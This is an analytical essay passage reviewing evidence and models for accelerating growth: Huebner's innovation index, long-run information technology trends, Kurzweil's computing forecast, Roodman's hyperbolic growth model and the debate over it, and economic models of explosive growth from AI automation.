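Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval weapons laboratory, used a much longer list of events in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005). He compared the number of innovations with world population and concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 and then declined. A model in which technology approaches an economic limit fitted his data better than unlimited exponential growth. He estimated that the world had already reached 85% of that limit and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

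According to Reason (2005), his list contained 7,200 innovations since the end of the Dark Ages. He also used American patents per head, which peaked in 1915 and had halved by 1985, but recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. That rise of half in fourteen years makes the patent data poor evidence of a permanent decline. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that patent law changed a good deal over the period.

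Huebner divides the number of innovations per year by world population, which more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2000. The number of innovations per year could therefore have quadrupled over that period while his rate fell slightly. His result is compatible with rising total innovation, but it conflicts with Kremer's assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size.

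John Smart, who ran a foundation for the study of acceleration, objected that much innovation now goes unnoticed. His example, reported in Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), was the modern car, whose design and supply chain depend on a huge amount of computation that nobody thinks of as invention. Huebner replied that if the people who chronicle technology did not notice an innovation, it was probably minor. Smart's objection is reasonable, but we cannot tell from it how much innovation the chroniclers missed.

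Huebner's list can be defended in the same way as the milestone lists. The Adam Smith Institute cites a 2012 study by Woodley, which found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and figures Charles Murray compiled separately for his book *Human Accomplishment*. Independent lists thus agree that innovation per head has declined, just as independent lists agree on a singularity around 2028, so agreement between lists evidently isn't enough to establish either conclusion.

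In *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He noted that only some had grown exponentially.

### A century of information technology

The most careful study of this kind is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues. They took six measures from a database by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee. Three were the amount of information that fits in a given volume, the speed at which a cable carries it, and the number of calculations a machine can do per second. The other three took cost into account. The data for five of the measures begin in the nineteenth century, with technologies such as punched cards and mechanical calculators. The study counted only record-breaking machines, so a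 slow computer built in 1990 did not affect the trend.

Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves that includes both the exponential and the hyperbola, estimating B in the growth equation from the data. The estimate was above zero for all six measures, by more than chance could explain, so the doubling times had shrunk. Unlike Hanson's fits to world output, their fits allowed for errors that persist from one observation to the next. They then compared four kinds of curve, using a score that penalises extra constants.

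| Curve | Constants, including two for the errors | Diverges? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 4 | no | rejected for all six measures |
| Hyperbola | 5 | yes | fits well |
| Double exponential | 5 | no | scores worse than the hyperbola on four of six |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | 6 | no | scores better than the hyperbola on five of six |

The last three were too close to rank definitively. The hyperbolas gave dates for a singularity, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be useful.

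The study is good evidence that information technology improved faster than exponentially over the century as a whole, but not that it was heading for a divergence, since two of the three surviving curves stay finite. The best-scoring curve jumps once from one steady growth rate to another. The economist William Nordhaus had found such a jump in the growth rate of computing speed around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this interpretation, because anyone who allows two trends must explain why there could not be a third.

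Plain exponentials have generally fit the data on technological progress well. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that falling costs followed exponentials closely enough to be useful in forecasting. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also models long-run performance gains as exponentials, with a separate rate for each technology, and treats S-curves as short stretches of these noisy trends.

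*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a faster-than-exponential trend in a composite measure of hand-held weapons over 800 years, from bows to modern rifles. But the energy of the projectile, an obvious measure of a weapon's power, follows no such trend. The researchers derived the composite measure and its growth law from the same data, so some of the regularity comes from their choice of measure.

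### Kurzweil's forecast for computing

Kurzweil's best evidence also came from computers. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and the points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and he thought it was doubling every year by 2001. He concluded that growth was double-exponential.

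His explanation appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys, and N the amount spent on computing. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power in use:

dW/dt = c·N·V

Since V is proportional to W, the percentage growth rate of W is proportional to N. If spending is constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does their percentage growth rate, and the growth is double-exponential.

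All the acceleration in this model comes from the rising budget, whereas Solomonoff's model diverges even with constant spending. Kurzweil knew that some similar equations diverge, but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world and because a double exponential matched the data.

The curve he fitted in 2001 gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000, and 10^16 in 2023. The second figure is also his later estimate of the power of a human brain. In 2023 the leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, could do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts its price that year at $30,000. That is about 7 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000, or about 1/150 of his forecast. The comparison is generous to him, because these operations use only 8 bits each and need less circuitry than ordinary arithmetic.

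Computing in 2023 had reached the level that Kurzweil's curve gave for 2016. From the curve's starting point in 2000, speed per dollar had doubled about every 19 months, while the curve required a doubling time of 14 months in 2000, shrinking to 11 by 2023. For 2026 the curve gives about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000. To match that, chips would have had to become over a thousand times cheaper per operation between 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI's price for the H100 fell only to $26,000 by 2025, and newer chips offer more speed per dollar but nowhere near a thousand times more.

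Kurzweil's own updated chart leads to a similar conclusion. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, he presented a 20-quadrillion-fold increase in inflation-adjusted computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 19 months on average. The recent rate is therefore close to the average for the whole period, whereas under a double exponential it should be much faster.

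He was right that computing would keep improving exponentially after older methods ran out. Processor clock speeds stopped rising much in the early 2000s because faster chips overheated, so designers turned to chips that do many calculations at once. He also predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. Strictly, Moore's law concerns the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip. Gordon Moore proposed in 1965 that this number would double every year, and revised the interval to two years in 1975. Transistor density was still rising in 2026, but each doubling was taking noticeably longer than two years.

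### The researchers behind the curves

A steady rate of improvement can hide a large increase in effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity in chips had fallen by about 7% a year over four decades.

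They found the same general pattern in farming and medicine. Crop yields per hectare kept rising, but it took more and more research to raise them by a given percentage, and to develop new medicines. Economists who later applied the method to Germany and China found falling research productivity there too.

Economists disagree about how to interpret this. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of a constant percentage gain as the standard. If researchers add the same number of kilograms to a field's yield each year, the percentage gain falls as the yield rises. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that researchers have become less effective. It matters less for divergence, which depends on whether the percentage growth rate rises.

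Evidence from patents is more doubtful. Park and colleagues found, in a widely reported study, that new patents have become less disruptive, but *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) attributes most of the apparent decline to missing citations to older patents.

The chip figures also contradict Kurzweil's equation. If it were right, an 18-fold increase in researchers would have cut the doubling time for transistor density from two years to about six weeks. The extra researchers only maintained the two-year doubling time.

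Nevertheless, the difficulty of finding ideas for better chips has grown slowly compared with how much chips have improved. Doubling every two years for four decades makes 20 doublings, so an 18-fold increase in researchers means that each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. In Jones's research equation, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.8, far above the −2.1 calculated from Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy as a whole.

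The 1990s arguments about self-improving machines lacked this kind of measurement. In Yudkowsky's sum, if each doubling takes 15% more work than the last, the time to infinity only grows from 4 years to about 4.7. Human researchers don't think twice as fast when chips double in speed, which helps explain why the real trend has been no faster than exponential.

The sum leaves out the cost of factories, though. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip plant doubles every three years. At that rate, it would rise from $20 billion today to the equivalent of the world's current yearly output in less than forty years.

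## The dispute over ten thousand years of growth data, since 2020

Most detailed measurements of technologies go back about a century, so writers on acceleration returned to total output for a longer record and asked whether it had followed a hyperbola since farming began. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published an analysis of historical growth rates in 2019. That April, the blogger Scott Alexander brought the 1960 equation to a wide audience in "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", which argued that population and output had accelerated together until about 1960, when the feedback between them broke.

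Two long studies in 2020 reached different conclusions. Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to world output and found that the fitted equation diverged around the middle of this century. (He posted the technical paper, dated June 2020, to a preprint server in May 2026.) Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for ancient times are too poor to show hyperbolic growth, and that a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains them at least as well. Each had commented on the other's draft, and the argument continued in the comments below Garfinkel's post.

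### A growth equation with random shocks

Roodman wanted to test the forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. Many economists would find this reasonable because population growth is slowing, output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and poor countries that grow faster tend to slow down once they catch up. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasters do better if they also take an "outside view", setting aside the details of a case and looking at how often similar things have happened before. Roodman used the history of the world economy since 10,000 BCE as his outside view.

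His model adds two things to the growth equation:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + random shock

Here Y is world output and δ (delta) is a constant rate of loss, as tools wear out and people forget skills. The shock is a small random push at every instant, which represents plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Its typical size in percentage terms is σ·Y^(B/2), where σ (sigma) is a constant estimated from the data.

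The timing of the shocks matters because a plague early in a century leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly for the rest of that century. Kremer's method missed this effect because it gave each interval between observations a separate error. Roodman accounted for it by changing the variable to Y^(−B), which turns his equation into one that financial economists already use and for which exact probabilities are available. In simulations that assumed history follows his equation, with B set in advance, his estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

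He preferred data starting in 10,000 BCE because he thought growth before the development of language might have followed different rules. After 1950 he used roughly one figure per decade, because yearly figures include short recessions and recoveries that could lower the estimate of B. This left 35 observations, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

### A date and a very small probability

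His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the fitted equation starts from 2019 output, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the possible futures, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The table compares these results with those from his other choices of data.

| Data used | B | Median year of explosion | Chance of no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | about 10^−138 |
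| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | about 10^−43 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | about 10^−153 |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | about 10^−69 |

In all four cases, the hyperbolic model fitted far better than one with a constant growth rate. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the explosion possible rather than inevitable, but the probabilities in the last column are too small to matter in practice.

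These probabilities measure only the chance of an economic collapse, because when B is above zero, output can't avoid an explosion any other way under this equation. Below about $69 million a year, losses outweigh growth and the economy shrinks towards nothing. Roughly 170,000 people would produce that much at the subsistence income of $400 a year that Roodman assumed for 10,000 BCE. So 10^−69 is roughly the chance that bad luck alone will shrink the economy of 2019 about a millionfold.

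The figure assumes that the equation is right and that its constants never change. It leaves out every ordinary reason for growth to stop accelerating, such as parents having fewer children or research becoming harder. Someone who was 99% sure the equation was right, and expected no explosion if it was wrong, would put the chance of no explosion at about 1%, which is about 10⁶⁷ times the figure in the table.

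Applying the model to a million years of data gives another reason for caution. Starting from the output of 1 million BCE, the fitted equation gives a 97.8% chance that the economy never takes off. It took off in one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that people may be living in one of the lucky histories, since nobody in the others could write about it, or that the model is seriously incomplete, which he thinks it surely is.

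### How well the equation fits

Roodman also simulated 10,000 histories forward from 10,000 BCE and marked where the real figures fell among them. Most lay between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This fit may be too good, because only a fifth of the observations should fall in that band if they were independent draws from a correct model.

The 35 data points are not independent. A history near the middle of the simulations in 1000 BCE will probably still be near the middle in 500 BCE. The simulations also vary widely. In a smaller set of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman also chose the equation's constants to fit the actual history, which tends to put that history near the middle. The band therefore shows that the equation can produce a history like the real one, which is a much weaker result than 35 successful predictions.

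A better test is to calculate where each observation falls in the range that the equation predicts from the previous observation. These percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one to the next. In Roodman's preferred fit they are spread evenly enough (p = 0.489), though he warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem. But they are not independent (p = 0.007). High percentiles cluster in the nineteenth century, and the percentiles fall steadily from 1960.

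For each date, he also fitted the model to only the earlier data and compared its predictions with the actual figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Four figures since 1990 were low. So the economy grew faster during industrialisation than the earlier trend implied, and more slowly in recent decades.

The pattern is easy to see in growth rates. The middle column below shows the rates calculated from Roodman's fitted constants and the output at the start and end of each period, leaving out the shocks.

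| Period | Growth per year from the equation | Actual average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.02% to 0.16% | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 | 0.16% to 0.20% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% to 0.32% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% to 0.40% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% to 0.56% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1913 | 0.56% to 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% to 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% to 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8% to 4.1% | 3.4% |
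| 1990–2010 | 4.1% to 6.0% | 3.4% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% to 7.1% | 3.5% |

The equation captures the general rise over several thousand years. But it implies that growth more than doubled between 1970 and 2019, when actual growth was lower than in the 1950s and 1960s and showed no upward trend.

The rule for the time left gives nearly the same answer without the fitted constants. With B at 0.55, an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, 28 years earlier, which is almost twice the actual rate. For 2047 to remain the date, growth in 2026 would have to be about 8.6% a year.

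The projected date of the explosion has moved as new data arrived, as did the dates from earlier curves. When Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000, the median projected date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047. With Bradford DeLong's older estimates of output, also ended in 2000, the date was 2022, which has passed.

The shocks are also unrealistic. Roodman chose their form because it made the equation solvable, and he warned that it might misstate how random history has been. With his constants, the typical shock grows from about 0.5% of output a year in 10,000 BCE to about 10% in 2019. But in his own data, yearly growth stayed between −1% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. The modern economy is far more erratic in the model than it has been in reality, so half a century of growth below the predicted rate looks less unusual than it should.

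The same equation gives different median dates for divergence when fitted to other series: 2175 for population, 2028 for output per person, and 2065 for output per person in France, which Roodman used to represent the most advanced economies. In his theory, quantities that drive one another should all diverge at the same moment, so the equation cannot describe all of these series at once. He had warned that a one-variable model suits total output better than the other series.

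### Figures for the ancient world

Both Kremer and Roodman took most of their ancient population figures from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes the compilers' defence of their early estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel tried to trace the sources of such figures, and as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

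Published estimates rarely differ by more than about 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy because, as Roodman points out, authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. In a widely used historical database, the estimated uncertainty is 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

The output figures are not independent evidence either. Roodman multiplied population by income per person, which he put at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, $467 in the year 1 and $453 in 1000. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population rose 42-fold and income per person by 17%, so for most of the record, growth in output is almost entirely growth in population. For many dates he estimated income by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His estimates therefore show average income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that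 survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off.

Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also tried shifting the whole series down or up by amounts that grew with the uncertainty. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 and the date between 2043 and 2050. The estimates therefore change little if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low, but a mistake in a single figure can change the shape of the curve.

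The apparent acceleration in population growth between 10,000 BCE and 1500 in Roodman's series depends on the estimate for the year 1. The series uses 168 million, so growth averages 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and 0.064% from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was instead 240 million, which is well within the range of modern estimates, both rates become about 0.04% and the acceleration disappears.

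Garfinkel estimated B from population data starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one date at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, B was not significantly above zero but was significantly below 1, the value Kremer's theory predicts. With data up to 1700, the range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, B was not significantly above zero until around the Industrial Revolution.

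Garfinkel then turned to archaeology. Researchers have estimated past populations in several regions by counting radiocarbon-dated human remains, charcoal and other finds, and correcting for the greater loss of older material. Most of their graphs show a sudden surge, which they often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and in many the population then levels off or declines. Hyperbolic growth would instead keep accelerating. But Garfinkel relied on published graphs, did no statistical tests on these series, and allowed about a one-in-three chance that they are useless for settling the question.

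Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who had disputed Ed Felten's history of growth rates, doubted in his reply that radiocarbon counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He added that the surges come at different times in different places, and that random shocks to steadily accelerating growth could produce similar graphs. The surges are also regional, while Kremer's theory is about the whole world. If regions took up intensive farming one after another, each region's population could surge and stall while the world's population grew more smoothly.

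Garfinkel had also looked at population estimates based on genetics. Another commenter explained that these measure "effective population size", which reflects genetic diversity and can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one expanding tribe replaces another. Garfinkel agreed that the estimates are probably weak evidence about total population.

The early record therefore does not show that growth was exponential or that it was hyperbolic. Christiano accepted the main point about data quality and agreed that it removes one piece of evidence for long-run acceleration. More recent work does not clearly restore that evidence, because Yakovenko found a sharp bend around 1693, which a single trend would not have.

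### One trend or one transition

Garfinkel tested a strict version of the hypothesis, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Roodman objected that any B above zero sends output to infinity in finite time, and his own estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His results for the years before 1700 count strongly against Kremer's value of 1 but only slightly against Roodman's. They are also compatible with zero, so they cannot show whether a divergence was coming.

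Adding the modern data gives a B well above zero, but a single jump in the growth rate would do the same. Garfinkel pointed out that if an economy did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew 2% every year, the same regression would find a significantly positive B. Roodman replied that statisticians can often detect when they have fitted the wrong curve, because the errors lie on the same side for long stretches, and that Kremer had checked for this. This is the proper test, but Roodman's own model fails it because its errors also lie on the same side for long stretches.

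Garfinkel leaned towards a single transition because most economic historians seem to describe one. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade made wages in England unusually high. It was therefore worth inventing machines that saved labour, and cheap coal made them worth running. Work in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and count. Together these conditions started a cycle of invention that later spread to other countries. This process could begin at one time and place without a long acceleration beforehand.

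The Industrial Revolution's start in Britain is awkward for a theory based on population. China had something like thirty times as many people as Britain but contributed few of the key inventions. Kremer's theory is not meant to predict which country will industrialise first, but this means it explains little of what historians find distinctive about the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel also mentioned the two Koreas, where different institutions produced growth rates that may have differed by a factor of ten for long periods. Roodman replied that economists count institutions as part of technology, and that more people may also try out more kinds of institution. This is possible, but it needs separate evidence.

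Growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much. Christiano took this as support for continuous acceleration. Garfinkel attributed much of it to wider trade and to crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, which grow on land unsuitable for wheat or rice. In China, population rose quickly in this period, but by one set of estimates income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. A larger population can therefore result from new land and new crops rather than faster invention.

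Garfinkel made the same point by imagining the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE on a much larger Earth, with as many people as live today. If discoveries get even slightly harder as knowledge accumulates, Kremer's theory implies that these hunter-gatherers would soon be innovating faster than people do now. Garfinkel admitted that the example stretches the theory unfairly, but it shows how heavily the theory relies on population size alone.

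Christiano objected mainly to the alternative, Hanson's series of exponentials. It has many more adjustable constants than Roodman's model, which has four, and this helps it fit the data. People also choose where to put the jumps after looking at the data. Even so, Christiano thought the series fitted the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition need not look like one exponential replacing another. That makes the idea more plausible but harder to test, because almost any rise over a few centuries would then count as a transition.

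Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about how much weight to give each period. Garfinkel focused on the period before 1700, because Kremer's theory and a single transition make different predictions there. Christiano preferred to measure time in doublings of output. On Roodman's figures, output doubled about 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and 8.1 times between 1500 and 2019, so on Christiano's scale the last five centuries count for slightly more than the previous 11,500 years.

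Christiano's scale is reasonable for forecasting, but it gives more weight to the recent lack of acceleration. Output doubled about 2.4 times between 1970 and 2019. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen to about 2.5 times its 1970 level, but it fell. Christiano agreed that decades of slower growth make stagnation more likely, though he still thought "the smart money" was on acceleration eventually continuing.

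Neither side's account of past growth establishes what will happen next. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that these may all be over. But he knew of no simple equation that generates such episodes, and he noted that Hanson's ever faster growth modes could also lead to a singularity. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps in the growth rate might give better than even odds of at least one more. Another jump would be enormously important, but it would not make growth diverge.

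Roodman also pointed out that any chance of infinite output makes the average output over all possible futures infinite. He used this to argue for taking extreme outcomes seriously. The argument is weak because the average would be infinite whether the chance was one in two or one in a trillion.

### Why Roodman thinks the economy is unstable

Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast that output will become infinite. He supports this with a theory in which output depends on several inputs. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 units to each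 input instead of 1. Each input goes from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the generation before.

Robert Solow's theory avoids this by assuming that labour and technology grow at constant rates whatever happens to output, so the economy ends up growing at a constant rate too. Roodman finds this assumption hard to accept over thousands of years, when output must affect every input. He also notes that population growth, the most natural source of steady growth, fell in the United States from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. The increase in the number of researchers may have offset this fall, in which case growth stayed steady by coincidence.

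Roodman's result holds even when ideas get much harder to find. In the example economy in his technical paper, natural resources have a share of one tenth, as land did in one version of Kremer's model, and all the other inputs respond to output. Constant output is then unstable whenever φ is above −9. Roodman recalculated the estimate of φ by Bloom and colleagues for a model in which research uses output instead of labour, and got about −3.0, which is above that limit.

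But the limit depends on extra output leading to extra people. If only inputs with a combined share of 0.1 fail to respond to output, output rises as the tenth power of technology in the long run. Labour's share in the example is 0.3, so if population follows its own course, as it does in rich countries, the share of inputs that do not respond rises to 0.4, and output rises only as technology to the power 1/0.4, or 2.5. The growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to A^(φ−1) times output, so it now varies as A^(φ+1.5) and rises with technology only if φ is above −1.5. The measured value is lower, at −3.0. Roodman's example therefore explodes if births respond to output as they did in the past, but settles down if they behave as they do now, unless something else replaces the missing people. He thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible candidate.

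Small differences in starting values can also decide the outcome in his simulations. In one, technology, capital and education all start at 0.03117, and after a long period of little change the economy explodes around 1800. In another, they start at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, and the economy decays forever.

Roodman then added natural resources that economic activity can use up. The stock starts out plentiful and renews itself at 0.1% a year. At first, the growing stock adds to output and brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output soars, it consumes resources much faster than they renew, so the stock collapses and output falls to zero. Almost until the collapse, the acceleration looks much the same as in the model without resources. A model can therefore reproduce the long rise in output without reaching infinity, and Roodman concludes that nobody should dismiss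 accelerating-growth models merely because the simplest ones diverge.

He hopes that this collapse is unrealistic, because people in the model never change their behaviour as resources run out. He takes it to show that the same feedback can lead to an explosion, a collapse or a complicated path between them. That conclusion is more believable than infinite output in 2047, but much harder to test. It counts most clearly against steady growth, which is close to what the world economy has had since about 1970.

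## Automated research and the conditions for divergence, since 2015

Machines could supply the extra workers that Roodman's example economy needs to explode. If a program can do a researcher's work, anyone with money can run more copies of it by buying more computers, so more output would again lead to more researchers. Since about 2015, economists have worked out under what conditions this loop would make growth diverge, and measurements from recent AI systems have begun to appear.

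### When output can buy workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give the condition for the whole economy. Let output be

Y = A·K^d

where A is technology, K is everything that output can buy more of, and d measures how strongly output depends on K. Research follows Jones's equation, with research effort R in place of population:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ

When growth is steady, technology grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the return to research, r. Each doubling of effort eventually doubles technology r times.

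If society doubles both K and its research effort, the extra K multiplies output by 2^d and the better technology eventually multiplies it by 2^r, so output rises by a factor of 2^(d + r). If d + r is above 1, output more than doubles, which leaves proportionally more to invest next time, and growth is hyperbolic.

Bloom and colleagues' data on American research give an r of about 0.32. At present output can buy equipment and buildings but not people, so d is about 0.3 and r + d is about 0.62. If machines did all the work that people do, output could buy every input except natural resources. With a resource share of one tenth, as in Roodman's example, d would be 0.9 and the sum 1.22, which is enough for growth to diverge.

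The algebra is sound, but the value of r comes from data on human researchers in an economy that grew by a few per cent a year. The condition also assumes that machines can replace people in every kind of work.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argued that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs to production, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, a plentiful input can replace a scarce one, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits production.

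Suppose production depends equally on information and labour, and information becomes ten thousand times more plentiful while labour stays the same. In the standard formula, output rises about 2,550-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, 100-fold if it is 1, and only about twofold if it is 0.5.

In Nordhaus's model, technical progress makes information capital, such as computers and software, more productive at a constant rate. If the elasticity is above 1, this capital's share of income rises towards 100%, and output becomes almost proportional to the amount of capital times its productivity. The growth rate then rises exponentially. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving 10% a year, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, because output grows much faster than labour's share of it falls.

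Nordhaus called this a singularity and set a practical threshold for it of 20% growth a year. But growth in his model is double-exponential, so even if the American economy had passed all his tests, it would not have been on course to diverge in finite time.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | close to 1, and the data cannot show which side | ambiguous |
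| Productivity growth rising | peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | slow fall since 1960 | negative |
| Information's share of all capital rising | rising, although the share of computers themselves recently fell | weakly positive |
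| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use computers | no broad gains | negative |

Even the positive results imply that a singularity is far away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. The share can also rise for other reasons, such as more expensive housing.

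Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that rapidly became cheaper. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1% a year.

These tests are good evidence that no gradual takeover by information was under way by 2014. They provide much less evidence about a feedback loop that starts only when machines can do most of a researcher's job, because no machine could do that at the time.

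### Two kinds of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguished two outcomes that writers on the singularity often confuse. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. Only a "Type II" explosion is a divergence, because output becomes infinite at a finite date. In their literature review *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek found that standard models allow both types, as well as a permanent rise in the growth rate and even a fall in it.

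Which type occurs depends on what machines automate. Suppose they do all the work of producing goods, but technology improves at a constant rate g for other reasons. Output is then A·K. If people save a share s of it, and equipment doesn't wear out,

growth rate of output = g + s·A

If technology grows at a rate g of 2% a year and s·A starts at 5%, output initially grows 7% a year. Technology doubles every 35 years, so output growth rises to 12% after 35 years and 22% after 70. This is a Type I explosion, much like the one in Nordhaus's simulation.

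If machines do all the research instead, and people make the goods, technology and capital drive each other:

dA/dt = K·A^φ and dK/dt = s·A·L

where L is a constant number of workers. With φ at 0, each quantity grows in proportion to the other, and both grow exponentially. With φ above 0, both diverge in finite time. When the number of researchers was fixed, a divergence required a φ above 1, so letting output buy researchers lowers the bar considerably. But the −2.1 measured for the American economy is still below it.

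Aghion and colleagues also showed that a divergence doesn't always require complete automation. Suppose machines do a share α of the work in production and a share β of the work in research, and the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. In the simplest version of their model, output diverges if

β > (1 − α)·(1 − φ)

If φ is −2.1 and machines do the same share of both kinds of work, that share would have to be about 76% for growth to diverge. Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong and links to correct proofs by the economist Philip Trammell and by an AI model, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

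Assuming an elasticity of 1 is generous to the case for divergence, because enough of one input can then always make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below 1, the same model produces no divergence until machines can do everything.

### What one unautomated task does to output

Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, each of which takes one worker a day. Ten workers make one unit a day. If machines then do nine of the tasks instantly and for free, all ten workers can move to the tenth task and make ten units a day. Output cannot rise further unless people get faster at the tenth task, however good the machines become at the other nine.

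The limit is higher if a shortage of one task's output can be partly made up with more of the others. The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use is equivalent to

highest possible output = f^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the original

where f is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below 1.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
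|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

The result is very sensitive to σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour. If people still do a tenth of tasks, the limit is about 66 times present output at the low end of that range and about 50 million times at the high end. Substitution between tasks may differ from substitution between capital and labour.

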